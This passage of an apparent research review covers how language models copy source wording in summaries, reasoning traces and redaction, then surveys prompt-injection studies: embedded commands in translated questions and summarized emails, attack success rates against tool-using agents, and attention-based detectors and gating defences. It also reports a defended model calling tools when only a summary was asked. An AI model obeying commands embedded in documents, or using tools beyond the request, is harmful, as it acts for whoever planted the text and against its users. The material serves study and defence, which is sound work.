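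The researchers' notes were also easier to read than the abstracts, while every model's summaries were harder. On a scale of US school grades, the notes scored 15.3, the abstracts 16.2 and the models' summaries 18.1 to 23.8. Lyu and Ke suspect the models rely on technical terms. Copying can't be the whole reason, because gpt-oss wrote the least readable summaries despite having the second-highest novelty of the five models.

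The evidence for newer models is indirect. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human summaries from five collections with summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The models followed the order of the source more closely, used a less varied vocabulary and shortened the text less. This suggests that they stay closer to the source, but it doesn't measure copied wording, because a summary can keep an article's order and still reword every sentence. Readers ranked the human summary above the model's in 66 to 90 percent of pairings, depending on the model.

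### Why some researchers increase copying on purpose

Rewording a sentence may change its meaning. *FEQA* notes that extractive systems are largely faithful because they copy sentences, whereas the abstractive systems of 2020 struggled to stay faithful without copying.

Copied wording is also easier to check. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, had GPT-4 answer questions mostly in word-for-word quotations and then rewrite those answers with increasing freedom. They compared the results with plain lists of source snippets. As the wording moved away from the sources, people rated the answers up to 200 percent more useful but took up to three times as long to verify a cited claim. The share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as half. Someone checking medical advice may prefer the quotation, but someone who asked for a plain explanation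 would not.

Iyer and Caragea (2026), in *BLooP*, raise copying without any training. Before the model starts writing, their program lists every pair of adjacent tokens within the article's sentences. At each step it looks up the last token written and adds a fixed amount to the logit of every token that follows it somewhere in the article. This is the rule that induction heads carry out, written as a separate program. For Llama 3.1 8B the amount was 3. Suppose the model has just written "old" and gives "bridge" a probability of 10 percent, and no other candidate follows "old" in the article. Adding 3 to a logit multiplies the odds by e³, or about 20, so "bridge" rises to 69 percent. (The probabilities are illustrative.)

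The intervention changed the top-scoring token in 7 to 15 percent of steps, depending on the model and the collection. On CNN/DailyMail, it raised ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs shared with a reference summary, from 17.0 to 18.1 for Llama and from 13.5 to 16.2 for Mistral Nemo. These gains are hard to interpret because the reference summaries are themselves mostly copied wording, so copying from the article tends to produce matches. BARTScore also rose, but it was computed with a BART model trained on CNN/DailyMail. Katwe and colleagues found that this model's summaries were 97 percent source wording, so the score may favour copying too.

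People compared Llama's summaries of 50 articles with and without the intervention. They judged the version with more copying more faithful for nine articles, less faithful for four, and equally faithful for the other 37. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as nine to four about a quarter of the time. The two versions tied on readability for every article.

The loss of novelty was larger. The intervention cut the share of the human writers' new words that appeared in Llama's CNN/DailyMail summaries from 4.0 to 2.0 percent, and the share of their new word pairs from 3.5 to 1.5 percent. The new wording that remained matched the human writers' choices slightly more often. Iyer and Caragea accept this loss for the sake of faithfulness, and their prompt, which asked for a paragraph summarizing the article, did not forbid reusing its wording.

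Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, apply the idea to answering questions from a supplied text. They looked at six models' answers to a set of 839 questions, with every unsupported passage marked, and found that the models that copied more from the text had fewer such passages. They then wrote three kinds of prompt. One has the model select relevant sentences and put them in order, another also allows short linking phrases, and the third has the model revise its answer repeatedly until it copies enough.

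The strictest prompts made answers less fluent, as measured by perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a language model. With Mistral 7B, answers built from reordered sentences averaged 47, against 21 for the revised answers and 19 for ordinary answers with citations. The revised answers scored 11 to 19 points higher than the ordinary ones on automatic faithfulness checks. But *Faithful or Extractive?* found that such scores tend to rise with copying, whether or not the content improves.

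The team next used 365 questions to train models to prefer the high-copying answers. On FaithEval, a test whose supplied texts contain false statements, the trained models beat the best competing method by 12.2 to 24.5 points in accuracy, and Llama 3 8B reached 92.8 percent. The training data included 241 FaithEval items. The team removed these from the test, but the models had still practised on the same kind of question. On ConFiQA, which was not in its training data, Llama 3 8B scored 5 to 9 points higher than the competitors that also hadn't trained on it. Both tests count an answer as correct if it matches the supplied text, even when the text is false. The method therefore reduces content that the text does not support, but Long and colleagues warn that it could also repeat a source's errors.

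After training, the models' internal activity associated with words from the supplied text looked almost unchanged, while the activity associated with words they would have produced from memory had shifted. The team infers that training weakened the models' confidence in their own knowledge without changing how they handle the supplied text. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from a two-dimensional plot of very high-dimensional data. If the inference is right, a model can copy more because the alternatives to copying have weakened, even if its copying components haven't grown stronger.

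### When reuse breaks an instruction

In *Exploring Iterative Controllable Summarization with Large Language Models*, Ryu, Do and colleagues (2024) tested how well models control the amount of source wording in their summaries. They asked for summaries with 85, 90 or 100 percent of their words taken from the source, accepted anything within 5 points, and allowed up to 20 attempts. GPT-4o never hit the target in 39 percent of cases. Llama 3 70B failed in 50 percent of cases overall, but its failure rate fell as the target rose, from 55 percent at a target of 85 to 37 percent at 90 and under 3 percent at 100.

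Llama failed least often when told to copy everything and most often when told to copy most things. The cause is more likely difficulty with counting than a tendency to copy against instructions. When the team told Llama how to calculate the percentage and had it explain its previous error, the overall failure rate fell to 0.18 percent.

Simplification is a better test, because a simplified sentence should normally differ from the original. In *Simplify-This*, Cohen, Bul and colleagues (2026) gave nine small models (under 1 billion parameters) various prompts asking for simpler sentences. With some prompts, more than half of a model's outputs were identical to the input. A few sentences may already have been as simple as possible, but not half of them, so the models were often failing to simplify. Two of the team's measures, BERTScore and LENS, often scored the copies highly because they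 preserved the meaning.

The models' training is a plausible cause of the copying. Only two of the nine models, both versions of Flan-T5, had been instruction-tuned. BART, which copied heavily under several prompts, was trained to restore damaged text to its original form, so the correct output for undamaged text was the text itself. BART may have continued doing that task, though Cohen and colleagues did not test this. Further training on pairs of complex and simple sentences generally gave the best simplification scores. The team first removed pairs whose two sentences were nearly identical, but they did not train a comparison model on the unfiltered data, so the benefit of removing those pairs is unknown.

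### Copying in reasoning traces

Many current models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Copy Less, Ground More* that these traces contain a great deal of text copied from the prompt. The models were asked to solve a problem, not to reword a text, so the copying broke no instruction. It is still relevant because it can take over a trace and prevent an answer, and because the researchers tried to remove it by training.

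One study tested seven models on arithmetic word problems buried in irrelevant numerical descriptions, and measured the share of three-token sequences in each reasoning trace that also appeared in the prompt. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens, this share ranged from 20.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 43.7 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. At 64,000 tokens, it reached 29.7 percent for Claude and 70.8 percent for Qwen3.5-Plus. Some of the increase may be due to accidental matches, because a longer prompt contains more distinct sequences. However, ten-token sequences rarely match by accident, and at 64,000 tokens more than half of those in Qwen3.5-9B's traces also appeared in the prompt.

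More copying was associated with less accurate answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 55 to 64 percent of the 64,000-token problems when less than 40 percent of the trace's ten-token sequences came from the prompt. As overlap rose above that level, accuracy fell to 11 percent and then to 0, while the traces grew from about 21,000 tokens to more than 58,000. Harder problems might have caused both the copying and the errors, so the team compared problems that needed the same number of steps. Among ten-step problems, accuracy was 69 percent at 20 to 40 percent overlap and 6 percent at 40 to 60 percent. This rules out the number of steps as the explanation, but it doesn't show that copying caused the errors, since a model may start copying because it has lost track of the problem.

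What the model copied also mattered. Correct traces overlapped more with the passages needed for the solution and less with the filler. Fang and colleagues built their remedy on this difference, using reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. Their score is

R = A + 0.1K − 0.3D

where A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, K is the trace's three-token overlap with the relevant passages, and D is its overlap with the rest of the prompt. Sequences that occur in both places do not count towards D. A correct trace with K = 0.2 and D = 0.4 scores 1 + 0.02 − 0.12 = 0.90. If D falls to 0.1, the score rises to 0.99. A wrong answer with the same low copying scores −0.01, so correctness still outweighs everything else.

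The team trained three Qwen3.5 models on 3,200 problems, and accuracy rose in all three. The table gives the average score on five other tests with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Before training | Reward for accuracy only | Accuracy plus relevant copying | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.2 | 70.2 | 61.9 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 65.6 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.5 | 75.3 | 72.9 | 77.4 |

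Most of the improvement came from ordinary training for accuracy. The full reward added 2.1 to 4.6 points and also reduced copying. In the 35B model, overlap on a retrieval test fell from 35.7 percent after accuracy-only training to 27.0 percent with the full reward, and the average trace shrank from 2,808 tokens to 2,066.

Neither the reward for relevant copying nor the penalty worked alone. The reward alone produced longer traces and lower scores than training for accuracy only. The penalty alone also hurt performance. On shorter contexts, the 9B model scored 72.0 with the penalty alone, compared with 78.5 when trained for accuracy only and 81.3 with both the reward and the penalty. The models needed some of their copying to solve the problems, so penalizing copying in general removed useful text along with the filler. The tests covered retrieval and reasoning, and they don't show whether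 the trained models would also copy less when asked for a summary or a translation.

One of the team's examples distinguishes copying from another kind of repetition. The task was to find the three most frequent words in a long list of nonsense words. Before training, the model used all 16,384 tokens it was allowed on a trace that was 97.6 percent copied from the list, and it never answered. After training for accuracy only, it stopped transcribing the list but repeated one candidate word, "hldjac", until it reached the token limit. After training with the full reward, it answered correctly in 2,920 tokens.

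## Redaction: names and numbers left in the text

Someone who asks for a medical record without the names wants the rest unchanged, so a model that redacts by rewriting the record has to copy almost every token and replace only a few. A summary, by contrast, can reuse much or little of the original wording.

Suppose six of a record's 200 tokens belong to names and telephone numbers. A model that returns the record unchanged still gets 194 tokens right, or 97 percent. The unchanged record also scores about 92 out of 100 on BLEU, the overlap score from the translation experiments, if the six tokens are spread out and a correct redaction replaces each with one placeholder. But the model's recall, the share of sensitive items it removed, is 0.

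Induction heads help with this task at 194 positions, where the record's next token is also the correct output. At the other six, they promote the token that should be removed. By then the output may have matched the record for dozens of tokens, which can make further copying more likely. So a model could recognize a name as sensitive and copy it anyway. It could also fail to recognize the name and copy it like any ordinary word, which would produce the same output.

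### How well models redact by rewriting

Garza, Kotal and colleagues (2025), in *PRvL*, tested language models on synthetic texts containing names, addresses, dates and other personal details. The models had to return each text with every detail replaced by a placeholder, such as NAME or DATE. The team fine-tuned some models on pairs of original and redacted texts, and instruction-tuned some on requests that included worked examples. In other tests, a program looked up similar solved examples and added them to the prompt. They also tested a tagger, a BERT model that labels each token as sensitive or ordinary, so that a separate program can mask the sensitive ones.

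The table shows some of the results. It counts an item as redacted even if the model chose the wrong placeholder.

| Model | Preparation | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Trained as a tagger | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| DeepSeek-Q1 | Instruction tuning | 99.4% | 98.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction tuning | 99.2% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4 | Examples in the prompt | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | Examples in the prompt | 97.0% | 86.0% |
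| DeepSeek-Q1 | Examples in the prompt | 87.8% | 52.1% |
| FalconMamba | Examples in the prompt | 88.4% | 44.3% |

The accuracy column has the problem illustrated by the 200-token record. FalconMamba left more than half of the sensitive items in place and still scored 88 percent. The paper's leakage score, SPriV, divides the number of leaked tokens by the length of the output, so the unchanged record would score 6/200 = 0.03, close to the perfect score of 0. The paper also gives two different SPriV values, 0.205 and 0.028, for Llama 3.2 3B with examples in the prompt. Recall is therefore the better measure.

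Without this preparation, the models often produced no redacted sentence. GPT-4 scored 33 on BLEU without the examples and 90 with them. Returning the whole input unchanged was probably not the usual failure, because most of a copy matches the correct redaction and would probably have scored higher than 33. *A Comparative Study of Light-weight Language Models for PII Masking* (2025) later reported a BLEU score of 91 for a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, just above the best result in *PRvL*. That score is weak evidence about leaks, because an unchanged copy of a text with few sensitive items can score as high.

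Garza and colleagues sort the errors into four classes:

- Over-redaction masks harmless text, such as the name of a restaurant.
- Under-redaction leaves a sensitive item in place.
- Mislabelling hides an item behind the wrong placeholder, such as one for an organization where an email address stood.
- Mask drift adds a placeholder where the source had nothing to hide, as when a NAME appears after "Thank you for your interest".

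Only under-redaction leaves in text that should have been removed. In the paper's example, "Here's what Jordan emailed on the 22nd", the output masks the date but keeps "Jordan". The masked date shows that the model was redacting. Garza and colleagues say that such errors often come from ambiguous phrasing or field-specific patterns, and elsewhere they use "Jordan" as an example of a word that can mean a person or a country. If that ambiguity caused the error, the model failed to recognize "Jordan" as a person's name. But the output would look the same if the model had recognized the name and copied it.

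### A benchmark that gives no credit for copying

*REDACTIONBENCH* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) treats redaction as a yes-or-no decision about each character. Its 200 documents are up to ten pages long and include tax forms, medical notes, emails, source code and server logs. About half are real and half synthetic. The team marked items as mandatory if they should be redacted in any setting and as contextual if their sensitivity depends on the circumstances.

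The benchmark's R-Score divides the number of mandatory items a model redacted by the total number of mandatory items plus penalties. Redacting harmless text or only part of a contextual item adds a penalty. Redacting or keeping a whole contextual item normally doesn't affect the score. A model that redacts five of six mandatory items and one harmless phrase scores 5 / (6 + 1) = 0.71. A model that redacts nothing scores 0, regardless of the document's length.

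Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average score, 0.71. GPT-5.4 scored 0.66, Qwen3.5 0.59 and GLM-5.1 0.56, while OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a much smaller tagger, scored 0.58. The benchmark predates the strongest models of late 2026. On a subset of 48 documents, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81, and the combined decisions of human participants scored 0.77. The participants also failed to redact 11 percent of the mandatory items they saw.

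Each of these general-purpose models listed the exact strings to redact in a call to an editing tool, and a program converted the list into redactions. The models never rewrote the documents themselves, so a name left in the text can't be a copying failure. Usually the model must have left the name off its list, though a faulty tool call would have the same effect. GLM-5.1, which had to write its list as a shell command, had a median score of 0.94 on medical documents and 0 on server logs. Broken commands might explain the zeros. The scores also fall when a model redacts too much, so they can't be used to count the names each model missed.

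### Did the model miss the name or copy it?

Asking the model to list the sensitive items in a document before redacting it would separate the two explanations. If a leaked name is missing from the list, the model probably didn't identify it as sensitive. If the name is on the list, the model identified it but copied it anyway.

The list might change the result. It reminds the model what to remove, but it also repeats each name in the context, which can promote copying. A more careful version would have the model write the list and the redaction in separate sessions. Suppose the redaction leaves ten names in the text, and the list from the other session contains two of them. Copying would be the more likely explanation for those two, and missed recognition for the other eight.

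None of the studies described here ran either form of this test, and very little of their evidence supports copying as a cause. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), from a children's hospital in Texas, is the most informative study of free rewriting. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues told eight language models to return 100 clinical notes exactly as written, except with placeholders for 18 categories of identifier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 211 of the 5,322 identifiers in the notes, about 4 percent.

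Sixty-one of those 211 were specific to the hospital, such as the abbreviation "TCH" or the name of a building. The original prompt didn't mention such items, and when the team added four categories of them, the misses fell from 61 to 13. The most likely explanation for the 48 fewer misses is that the model originally had no reason to treat the text as sensitive. The drop doesn't prove this, because a more specific instruction could also make the model more likely to write a placeholder than to copy the word.

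Abbreviations and buildings made up 53 of the original 61 misses, and the new prompt named both. So some of the 13 remaining misses were probably in categories the model had now been told to remove. Those could be copying failures or abbreviations the model still did not recognize.

The other 150 misses were ordinary identifiers, such as names and dates, which the original prompt already covered. Their cause is unknown, and some may not be leaks. The scoring program searched the output for each identifier's exact text, so it could count the month of May as a leaked person called May. It would also count a name as missed if the model masked it nine times and left it once. Copying would be a plausible explanation for that kind of miss, since the model had evidently recognized the name elsewhere in the note.

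*Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (2026) gives an example in which a language model redacted a short medical case. The model masked the pronouns and the patient's age but kept the word "brother" both times it appeared, while two masking systems removed both mentions. This consistency suggests that the model judged the word harmless rather than missed it. The example is only an illustration and doesn't show how often this happens.

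Models also fail when the instruction specifies what to remove. In *Privasis*, Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) asked models to delete particular details from a record or make them vaguer, for instance by changing "March 3rd" to "Early March". GPT-5 fully succeeded on 70 percent of ordinary records and 13 percent of hard ones. Fairly rare errors can produce such low rates. For example, if a hypothetical record has 20 details and a model handles each correctly with a probability of 0.98, it gets the whole record right 67 percent of the time. With a probability of 0.9, that falls to 12 percent. The models were told which details were sensitive, so a lack of instruction doesn't explain the failures. But a model told to remove an appointment's date must still find every mention of it, so a date left in the text could mean that the model missed it or that the model found it and copied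 it anyway.

Lison and Anderson (2025), in *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks*, come closest to the test because they give the model the exact strings to change. They wanted to stop people tracing a redacted court case or biography to its original by searching for a rare phrase. A program listed phrases of up to eight words that, alone or in combination, occurred in only one document in the collection. Qwen3-4B, a small model, then rewrote the text a few sentences at a time to remove them.

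This removed about 99.8 percent of the rare phrases. A few remained because the model repeatedly failed to find a suitable rewording. The prompt contained these phrases, so a failure to recognize them can't explain why they remained. They are the clearest cases here of a model keeping text it was explicitly told to change, although the cause may have been a lack of alternatives more than a tendency to copy.

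The final figure also does not show whether the model copied many of the listed phrases or few on its first pass. The program repeated the request until none remained, partly because the model did not always follow its instructions. Even if each pass left 20 percent of the phrases in place, only 0.2⁴ = 0.16 percent would remain after four passes.

### Tagging compared with rewriting

If copying caused many leaks, a model should leak more when it rewrites a text than when it only lists the sensitive items. Developers use both designs. In *RedactOR* (2025), the model returns a list of identifying phrases, sorted by type. In *PAPILLON* (2024), the model redacts the text first, and a program then compares the two versions to find what was removed. *PAPILLON* uses this order because models may miss items when they extract them directly from a long text. So a model that leaves a name off its list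 may still be able to recognize it. But when rewriting, GPT-4o-mini sometimes changed text that should have stayed the same.

Systems that never rewrite anything also leak names. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested a pattern-matching program on 100 synthetic résumés. The program removed every telephone number and every résumé owner's name, which it had been given in advance. It missed the names of all 100 references, because an unknown name has no fixed pattern. Three designs that added a trained name tagger caught them all. Taggers do less well on real text. *Redakto* (Saha, Röhr and Bießmann, 2026) reports average recall of 92 to 94 percent for three taggers trained on German emails.

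The available comparisons don't show that rewriting leaks more. In *PRvL*, the BERT tagger and the best rewriting model had almost the same recall. On English texts from another collection, the tagger's recall was 74 percent, and three rewriting models ranged from 69 to 78 percent. In Spanish and Italian, the rewriting models mostly did better, even though the tagger masked a lot of harmless text, which should have raised its recall. In the hospital study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed 96 percent of identifiers by rewriting, while two purpose-built systems removed 76 and 80 percent. One of these systems normally uses a list of each patient's details, which the team withheld. All these comparisons are between different models, so a rewriting model's better recognition of identifiers could offset some leaks from copying.

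*Surprise Masking* (2026) compares masking with sending selected sentences to GPT-5.5, and measures how often someone could still identify the person. With one filter, the person was identifiable 45 percent of the time after direct masking and 28 percent after sending sentences to GPT-5.5. But the first method had a budget of only 1 percent and the second had 10 percent, so the difference may come from the budget rather than the design. Someone can also be identified without a leaked name. *RedacBench* (2026) points out that capable models can infer a person's location, age or income from seemingly harmless text.

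A fair comparison would have the same model list the items to redact and, separately, rewrite the same documents without them. Brynjólfsson and colleagues noticed that their models did better with a file-editing tool than with free-form queries. This suggests that listing may work better, but a free-form query doesn't necessarily ask for a rewritten document. Their benchmark also includes small models from distil labs that return a redacted text followed by a list of the items they replaced. Counting the listed items that remain in the text would give a first estimate of how often a model copies what it has recognized. These models have about 3 billion parameters or fewer, so the estimate might not hold for larger ones.

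## Prompt injection: obeying a text instead of transforming it

When a document contains a command, a translation should render it in the new language, and a summary can mention it or leave it out. In a prompt injection, the model obeys the command instead, which is roughly the opposite of a copying failure, and its output may reuse hardly any of the source's wording.

The difference is clearest when the user has asked for a copy, because the model should then repeat the command instead of obeying it.

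### A task on which larger models did worse

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The organizers gave third prizes to 11 of the 99 submissions and awarded no second or grand prize, because no task met the criteria for those. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, trained with between 10¹⁸ and 10²³ arithmetic operations.

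One of the winning tasks, Prompt Injection, asks a model to repeat or capitalize sentences. The prompt contains several solved examples and tells the model not to follow instructions in the sentences that come next. The last sentence includes a command. People who checked a sample of the task's answers agreed with all of them, so the instruction was clear enough to humans.

The smallest models did badly because they couldn't do the basic task. Scores improved up to about 10²¹ training operations, by which point the models could follow the examples and copy the sentence. Beyond that, scores fell in every series of models. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the larger models had started to obey the embedded command. The worst scores among large models came from two series that developers had trained further on human preferences. This fits the explanation, because such training makes models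 more likely to follow instructions.

The organizers measured loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives the correct text, so the scores don't measure how often a model obeyed. In their published example, the correct text is only the first word of the sentence to be copied. A model that gives this word a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3, and one that gives it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Both would probably write something else, but the second has twice the loss. As the organizers point out, part of the decline could come from larger models being more confident in a wrong output.

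"Inverse Scaling: When Bigger Isn't Better" attributes the decline on Prompt Injection to a "strong prior", meaning that a model prefers to repeat memorized sequences over following instructions in the prompt. This explanation fits two other winning tasks, Resisting Correction and Memo Trap, in which familiar wording competes with the prompt. It fits Prompt Injection poorly, because the user's instruction and the embedded command are both in the prompt, and a model can obey the command without reciting anything. The label applies only if "prior" is read more loosely, as a learned habit of complying with whatever command came last.

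The organizers' label for Pattern Match Suppression, "distractor task", fits Prompt Injection better, but not perfectly. A distractor task is an easier task that resembles the real one and that models master first. In Prompt Injection, the models mastered the real task first, because continuing a pattern of examples takes less ability than following a written command. The command distracted them only once they were capable enough to carry it out.

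*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) supports this account with newer models. It reports that small Qwen3.5 models were good at tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text but ignored an instruction that changed the task. Larger ones followed it, with the transition at around 4 to 9 billion parameters. In this study, the model was supposed to follow the changed instruction. The same ability could make a larger model more likely to obey a command in a document, unless it also learns whose instructions to follow.

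### Answering a question instead of translating it

Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024) extended the contest's idea to translation in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*. They took 817 English questions from a test of factual accuracy, produced German, French, Romanian and Russian versions with a translation program, and removed the bad translations. They then added an instruction to each question to answer it instead of translating it. They tested models from six families, with 61 million to 175 billion parameters.

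BLEU scores did not reliably distinguish translations of a question from answers to it. In one example, a good translation scored 23, while an answer that shared more words with the reference scored 39. Sun and Miceli-Barone therefore counted the outputs that ended in a question mark, as every correct translation should.

Without the added sentence, larger models generally did better. With it, the effect of size varied:

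| Models | Effect of size when the text contained a command |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 and InstructGPT, from English into German and French | Best at 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters, much worse at 175 billion |
| Llama 2 without an example translation, into English | Worse with size |
| Llama 2 with one example translation | Better with size, or a slight dip and recovery |
| Llama 2 Chat | A dip and recovery |
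| T5 and FLAN-T5 | No clear trend |

Two later OpenAI models of the largest size, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, reversed the decline. So size alone did not make a model obey.

In the same experiment, Llama 2 repeated English questions instead of translating them when it had no example to follow, even without an embedded command. The copies ended in question marks and counted as successes, but their BLEU scores were below 10. With one example translation in the prompt, Llama 2 translated well, and its resistance to embedded commands no longer fell steadily with model size. Because the example helped with both copying and obeying embedded commands, the two failures may share a cause, such as a weak grasp of what the user wants, but the example could also have helped with each for a different reason.

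Models more often answered a question instead of translating it when the question was in English. Without an embedded command, 90 to 93 percent of outputs ended in a question mark, a sign that the model had not answered the question, when models translated into English, compared with 71 to 75 percent when they translated from it. With a command, the figures for German were 63 and 49 percent. Copied questions also end in a question mark, which inflated the figures for translation from English, so the true gap was probably wider. Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest that a question distracts a model more when it is in the language the model knows best.

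The same researchers later tested systems entered in a 2024 translation competition, along with commercial services, in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (Miceli-Barone and Sun, 2024). General-purpose models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 answered 46 percent of the questions that carried a direct command, compared with 26 percent for language models fine-tuned for translation and 14 percent for online translation services. GPT-4o mini classified the outputs, and it also labeled 6 to 7 percent of these systems' outputs as answers when there was no command. Better translation systems tended to resist commands better, but translation quality accounted for only 14 percent of the variation in attack success.

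A translation service can become more exposed to prompt injection when it adopts a general-purpose model. According to The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*, Google moved its translation service to Gemini models in late 2025, and users then found that a command embedded in the text could make it answer a question instead of translating it. Others had mixed success repeating this. One commenter on the forum post *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model* got an answer in a desktop browser but not with mobile settings, and suspected Google was running different translators. These reports don't show how often the service fails.

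### Commands in emails that a model summarizes

*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the most recent figures for summaries. It tested models on summarizing emails, some of which contained commands to send a message. Llama 3.3 70B obeyed in 2.1 percent of cases. SecAlign, a version fine-tuned to ignore such commands, obeyed in 12.7 percent. It used tools in 30 percent of its responses, even though the user had asked only for a summary. The team suspects that the general instructions about tools encouraged it to use them. The messages it made up sometimes included details from the embedded command.

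These low rates apply to a fixed set of emails. The team also tested agents that act through tools, using an attacking model trained to find commands that worked on a particular target. The highest success rates were 99 percent against Llama 3.3 70B, 97 percent against GPT-OSS-20B and 36 percent against the newer GPT-5.6 Luna. A model can therefore ignore nearly all the commands in one collection and still be unable to reliably tell documents from instructions.

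### The distraction effect

A model chooses its first output token using the internal state at the last token of the prompt. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko et al., 2024) examines where attention from that token goes in five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. On ordinary inputs, certain heads attended strongly to the user's instruction. When the data contained a command, their attention moved from the instruction to the command, which the paper calls the distraction effect.

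To find the heads, they used 30 sentences written by GPT-4, with and without an added command. For each head, they added up the attention from the last token to all the tokens of the user's instruction. They kept the head if

m₁ − 4s₁ > m₂ + 4s₂

where m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of this sum for ordinary inputs, and m₂ and s₂ are the same for inputs with a command. Suppose a head gives the instruction 60 percent of its attention on ordinary inputs and 20 percent on the others. If both standard deviations are 4 points, the comparison is 44 against 36, and the head qualifies. If they are 6 points, it is 36 against 44, and the head does not. (These numbers are illustrative.)

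In Llama 3 8B, only about three of the 1,024 heads qualified, or 0.3 percent. These heads' average attention to the instruction serves as a detector, with a low value indicating an embedded command. Across the five models and two collections of attacks, the detector ranked a random attacked input as more suspicious than a random ordinary one 97 to 100 percent of the time. On one collection, Llama 3 scored 99 percent with the selected heads and 82 percent with all its heads.

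The detector still needs a cutoff between normal and suspicious values. Hung and colleagues found that data length had little effect on the attention score, but *AttnTrace* (2025) reports that the best cutoff changes with context length. A cutoff chosen on short texts might therefore fail on a long document.

The attention shift could be useful for detecting attacks without being the cause of obedience. A command might attract attention because it is a command, whether or not the model obeys it. Hung and colleagues found less attention to the instruction for kinds of attack that succeeded more often. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) compares successful and failed attacks more directly. On a Qwen model, the average score for attention to the untrusted text was 0.81 for successful attacks and 0.48 for failed ones. On a Gemma model, the scores were 0.77 and 0.52. So the shift is associated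 with obedience as well as with the presence of a command, but something earlier in the network could still cause both the shift and the obedience.

### Does changing attention change obedience?

Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, offer some evidence that the instruction and the command do not simply compete for attention. If the two did, a defensive instruction that attracts more attention should leave less for the command. Li and colleagues studied models that grade students' answers, to which students may add text meant to raise the grade. They measured attention in Qwen3-4B, a small model, with three defences.

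| Defence | Attention to the defence | Drop in attention to the embedded command |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer, marking it as data | 0.073 | 54.5% |
| After the answer, warning about manipulation | 0.071 | about 28% |
| After the answer, restricting the final grade | about 0.090 | about 32% |

The defence that received the most attention did not reduce attention to the command the most. Li and colleagues think the first defence worked best because the model read how to treat the answer before it read the answer itself. But the defences also differed in wording, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position.

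The comparison is only a weak test of the distraction effect because it measures attention to the command, not whether the grade changed. It also averages over all attention heads, which could hide a shift in just a few of them.

Shilov and colleagues provide a better test because they changed the attention itself. Their method labels each token as trusted, such as the user's request, or untrusted, such as a retrieved email. Every head has learned gates, which multiply its attention to each kind of token by a number between 0 and 1. The method then rescales the head's attention to add up to 1. If a head divides its attention equally between trusted and untrusted text, multipliers of 1 and 0.1 reduce the untrusted share from 50 percent to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9 percent.

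The team trained the gates on pairs of responses, one that followed the user and one that followed an embedded command. For Llama 3.3 70B, this meant adjusting 46,080 numbers while the model's original weights stayed fixed. On AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 23.1 to 0.9 percent. Against attacks tuned to a particular model, the highest success rate fell from 99 to 1 percent for Llama and from 97 to 10 percent for GPT-OSS-20B. Redistributing attention was the only change, so it must have reduced obedience to embedded commands. Llama's success at ordinary tasks fell from 34 to 18 percent on one benchmark but stayed about the same or rose on three others.

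Most gates reduced attention to untrusted text, but a minority increased it, so the result does not mean that models obey simply because they attend too much to the document. The team tested the two groups of gates separately on GPT-OSS-20B, which had to summarize emails and flag any embedded commands.

| Active gates | Obeyed the command | Flagged the command |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86% | 11.03% |
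| Only those that reduce attention to untrusted text | 0.31% | 3.60% |
| Only those that increase it | 0.32% | 28.20% |
| All | 0.37% | 3.11% |

Obedience fell by about the same amount with either group. The model rarely obeyed to begin with, so the differences in obedience are based on few cases, but the difference in flagging is large. Shilov and colleagues conclude that some heads help the model recognize an embedded command, and that these heads must attend to the untrusted text to do so.

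Attention heads that carry names and figures from an email into its summary also have to attend to the email. A gate that weakened these heads could reduce copying, including the copying a good summary needs. The team's tests measured obedience and task success, not reused wording, so they don't show whether the gates would help with copying failures.

### From recognizing a command to acting on it

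*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) proposes that models judge who is speaking more by how a text sounds than by its label. A command on a web page that sounds like a user's request produces internal activity similar to that of a real request. Before the model had written anything, the degree of similarity predicted whether an attack would succeed. This explanation is compatible with the attention findings. In GPT-OSS-20B, the learned gates also made the model's internal activity for embedded commands less like its activity for user text.

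A model may obey a command even when its internal activity contains information about whether to carry the command out or treat it as text. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) placed the same command after a request to carry it out and after a request to summarize it. A simple classifier given Qwen2.5-7B's internal activity could usually tell the two cases apart, even when quotation marks pointed to the wrong answer.

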